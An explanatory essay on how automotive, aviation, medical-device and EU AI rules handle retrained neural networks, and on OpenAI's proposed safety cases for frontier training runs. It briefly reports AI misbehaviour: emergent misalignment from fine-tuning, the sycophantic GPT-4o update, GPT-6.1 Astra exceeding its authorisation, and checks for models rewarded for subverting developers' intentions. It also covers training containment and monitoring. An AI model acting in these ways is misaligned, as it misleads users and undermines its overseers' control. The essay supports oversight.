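The first edition of ISO 21448, published in 2022, added a clause on the period after drivers start using a function. According to ISO, the clause covers measures such as monitoring the fleet for incidents, and how carmakers evaluate and resolve the problems they find. If they modify the system to resolve a problem, the standard also provides for updating the information behind the system's specification and design. A retrained sign detector therefore goes back to an early stage of the process instead of only repeating the last test.

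The standard treats known and unknown hazardous scenarios separately. The missed stop sign is now a known scenario, but many of the failures that retraining introduces will be unknown until someone looks for them.

An update can be acceptable even if it introduces new failures. Abbaspour and colleagues list several principles that carmakers can use under ISO 21448 to decide how much risk is acceptable. One requires a system to be at least as good overall as the one it replaces. Another, positive risk balance, allows new risks if the overall safety benefit outweighs them. Suppose retraining reduces a detector's misses from 100 to 60 per 10,000 pedestrians, but raises its misses among wheelchair users from two to six. The update could meet the overall criteria, but carmakers also divide these into targets for each class of scenario, and it could fail a target for wheelchair users.

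ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds guidance for AI components. Abbaspour and colleagues report that it recommends following this guidance whenever a safety-critical component contains an AI model. A retrained detector is still such a component, so any argument about its data, training and testing must also hold for the new version.

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a set of safety cases that the National Academies describe as detailed and evolving. It also uses safety performance indicators, which are measurements tied to particular claims in a safety case. For example, if the claim is that a detector never misses a stop sign for more than five frames in a row, an indicator can count violations on the road. A rise in violations after an update would show that the claim no longer holds, but only after cars had started missing signs.

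These standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. In countries that apply UN Regulation No. 156, carmakers must by law assess whether a software update affects a type-approved system or the vehicle's safety. If the update affects the approval, they must go back to the approval authority. The regulation does not provide a method for determining what retraining has affected.

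### Aviation

European aircraft rules distinguish minor changes, which have no appreciable effect on airworthiness, from major ones. A design company with the right privileges can approve its own minor changes, while major changes generally go to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). This distinction is hard to draw for a neural network. If retraining changes an obstacle detector's answer on one test image in 1,000, whether the effect is appreciable depends on which images are affected and what else the detector now misses.

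EASA's guidance on machine learning, whose second issue appeared in 2024, covers only models that stop learning before approval. Developers train the model, freeze its weights and then verify the frozen version, so it is clear which network the evidence describes. A retrained version still needs its own evidence. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, a first step from guidance towards rules. Committees at SAE and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aviation, have worked on a joint standard for machine learning, numbered ARP6983 and ED-324.

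### Medical devices and plans for future changes

In the United States, the maker of a medical device that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared must usually submit it again if a change could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. Almost any retraining of a diagnostic network could do so. In December 2022 Congress gave manufacturers an alternative, the predetermined change control plan, with which the FDA approves a set of future changes together with the device. The agency's final guidance for AI, issued in December 2024, sets out how this works:

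1. The manufacturer describes the specific changes it intends to make, such as retraining a network on images from a new type of camera.
2. It writes a protocol for making them. The protocol covers how it will collect data and keep test data separate, how it will retrain, which tests the new version must pass, and how it will release the update and inform users.
3. It assesses the benefits and risks of each change, including how the changes could affect one another.
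4. The FDA reviews the plan as part of the application for the device.
5. The manufacturer later makes a change according to the protocol. If the new version passes, the manufacturer records the results and releases it without another application.
6. If the new version fails a test, the manufacturer does not release it. A change outside the plan falls under the ordinary rules and may need a new application.

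An early example is Caption Guidance, software that helps medical staff take ultrasound images of the heart. The FDA authorised it in February 2020 and later highlighted the manufacturer's use of a predetermined plan for future modifications. Congress wrote such plans into law almost three years after the authorisation.

How well a plan protects patients depends on the tests in the second step. Suppose a network for detecting eye disease must find at least 90% of cases. The old version finds 900 of 1,000, and the retrained one finds 910 and passes. The retrained version finds 50 cases that the old one missed, but it misses 40 of the 900 that the old one found, a conditional negative flip rate of 4.4%. If the plan had also limited that rate to 2%, the manufacturer could not have released the update. A plan can include such a limit, but a manufacturer that thinks only about average accuracy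 may leave it out.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to put them through a conformity assessment and to repeat it after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn in use, changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation do not count as substantial.

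A provider that retrains without such a plan has to test the system to find out whether it still complies. The result depends on what the tests measure. The Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy, and a retrained network can keep the same accuracy while failing different people. In that case, the provider could argue that the system still complies and needs no new assessment.

Amendments in 2026 postponed the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). For cars and aircraft, the Act leaves most requirements to those sectors' own legislation.

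For general-purpose models, the European Commission's 2025 guidelines use the size of a modification to decide who is responsible. As a rough threshold, a company that modifies another company's model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power of the original training. This threshold is practical but a poor indicator of danger. Betley and colleagues produced emergent misalignment by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 examples, which would almost certainly fall far below the threshold.

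### Safety cases for training frontier models

The most capable language models change continually during training, and some researchers want safety cases to cover that stage too. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy, and counted fine-tuning as development. Safety cases usually focus on deployment, and Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) include that focus in their definition of a safety case in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*.

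On 28 September 2026, the day it said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Unlike the rules for aircraft and medical devices, this would not require anyone to judge first how much the training will change the model. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be difficult, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

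Nobody can test the finished model before a training run starts, so the documentation has to rely largely on the training process and the safeguards around it. OpenAI's guidelines cover measures to discourage misaligned behaviour during training, the isolated environments in which the model runs, and live monitoring. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that they also recommend attacking these environments with checkpoints, copies of the model saved during training. Engineers can then check whether an environment still contains the model as its abilities grow.

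The guidelines also set out how a run can be challenged or stopped, according to 卜's report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Another member of the team looks for flaws in the safety argument and writes a dissent, and the training team must respond. The senior reviewers include a head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. If engineers discover a problem that could invalidate the safety argument, such as a new security flaw, they must activate a plan to pause all affected runs.

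After a serious incident, OpenAI wants researchers to look for the cause with targeted ablations, in which they repeat training with one component removed. The company did not report running such a test on the user-feedback reward after the GPT-4o update.

The Indian Express notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning and leave out deployment. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) that it has since introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. A model that passes the first review can still fail a later one.

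OpenAI writes and enforces these rules itself, but it has invited four outside organisations to assess its models during training and internal use, to complement the safety cases. One of them, Apollo Research, will have a team of six at the company for four months to examine, among other things, whether training rewarded models for subverting their developers' intentions. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they have less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. The assessors will have to track which checkpoint each finding describes, because the company can keep training a model while they work.

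OpenAI's plans for GPT-6.1 Astra show why each training run needs its own documentation. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI hopes to create future versions by putting the same base model through further reinforcement learning. Those versions might stay within their authorisation better than the shelved model, but they could also regress in other ways.

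### When each rule reopens the safety argument

| Rules | What reopens the argument | What the developer then owes |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | A modification to address a risk, including one found in the field | Updated inputs to specification and design, and a new evaluation of the affected scenarios |
| European aircraft certification | Any design change, with more scrutiny if its effect on airworthiness is appreciable | Evidence for approval by the company or EASA |
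| FDA | A change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness | A new application, or recorded test results if an approved plan covers the change |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | An unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose | A new conformity assessment |
| OpenAI's training guidelines | The start or continuation of a frontier reinforcement learning run | Safety documentation, a dissent and approval by senior reviewers |

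A rule based on effects can encourage developers of neural networks to test too little. A company that tests a retrained model only briefly may see no significant effect and conclude that it owes no further evidence. Under OpenAI's guidelines, a developer cannot avoid documentation by testing less, but it must document even runs that turn out to be harmless.

### Evidence from recalls

Recall and incident files could show whether retraining has harmed people in practice, but only if they separate its effects from those of other changes. An update to a car may include a retrained detector along with changes to the tracker and braking software. If cars start braking for no reason the next day, the timing suggests that the update is responsible, but not which part of it. Investigators would need to run the old and new detectors on the same recordings, with the rest of the software unchanged,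 and include the result in the file.

The GPT-4o update is a documented failure in use, but the explanation comes from OpenAI, not a regulator. The flip rates from laboratory tests do not make up for the lack of a regulator's account, because they measure wrong answers, not injuries.

### Can regulators approve changes they cannot predict?

Engineers cannot say in advance what retraining will change, but the FDA's procedure for a predetermined plan mainly requires them to specify what they will do to the network and which results would stop the release. They do not need to predict, for example, that retraining will break the detection of small lesions if the protocol tests small lesions separately and blocks any version that does worse on them.

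Reviewing each update individually would not remove the uncertainty either. A regulator cannot predict the effects of retraining from the weights any better than the manufacturer can, so it would mostly examine the same kinds of test results. Review would also leave patients exposed to the old version's known failure until the regulator decides. For many applications, the FDA aims to decide within 90 days of its own review time.

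Fixing the criteria beforehand also prevents developers from adjusting them after seeing a result they like. A rule requiring developers to resolve expert testers' doubts before release might have stopped OpenAI's April 2025 update of GPT-4o, whatever users thought of it.

The same case is also the best argument against relying on advance approval. None of OpenAI's required tests measured sycophancy, so a plan based on those tests would have let the update through. A protocol protects against the failures people anticipated when they wrote it, but retraining can introduce others. A reviewer who looks at each new version can notice something odd and ask for an unplanned test, whereas a manufacturer following an approved protocol has no obvious reason to look further once the new version has passed.

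Small losses in performance can also add up over repeated updates. Suppose a plan lets the share of cases the network finds fall by up to 0.5 percentage points with each update, to account for chance. After eight updates, that share could be 4 points lower than in the version the FDA examined, even though every update passed. The protocol can prevent this by also comparing each version with the original.

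Advance approval is therefore most defensible for a device with a narrow task, such as deciding whether an image shows eye disease. Such a device can make only a few kinds of error, experts can establish the right answers, and the protocol can limit negative flips overall and in each important group of patients. The protocol should also require fresh test images for each update, release in stages, and a return to the regulator if the device does worse in use than in the tests. Even then, the approval should cover only changes similar to those the manufacturer has described, since a protocol designed for adding images from a new camera may not test for the errors that arise when the network learns to detect a second disease.

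The case is much weaker for a general-purpose language model, because nobody can list all the ways its behaviour might get worse. Developers can still commit to a procedure in advance, as OpenAI proposes to do, and a test for a known problem can work, as it did when GPT-6.1 Astra exceeded its authorisation. But passing such a procedure is weaker evidence of safety for these models, so people who did not train the model need access and authority to look for failures the plan does not cover and to stop the release if they find one.
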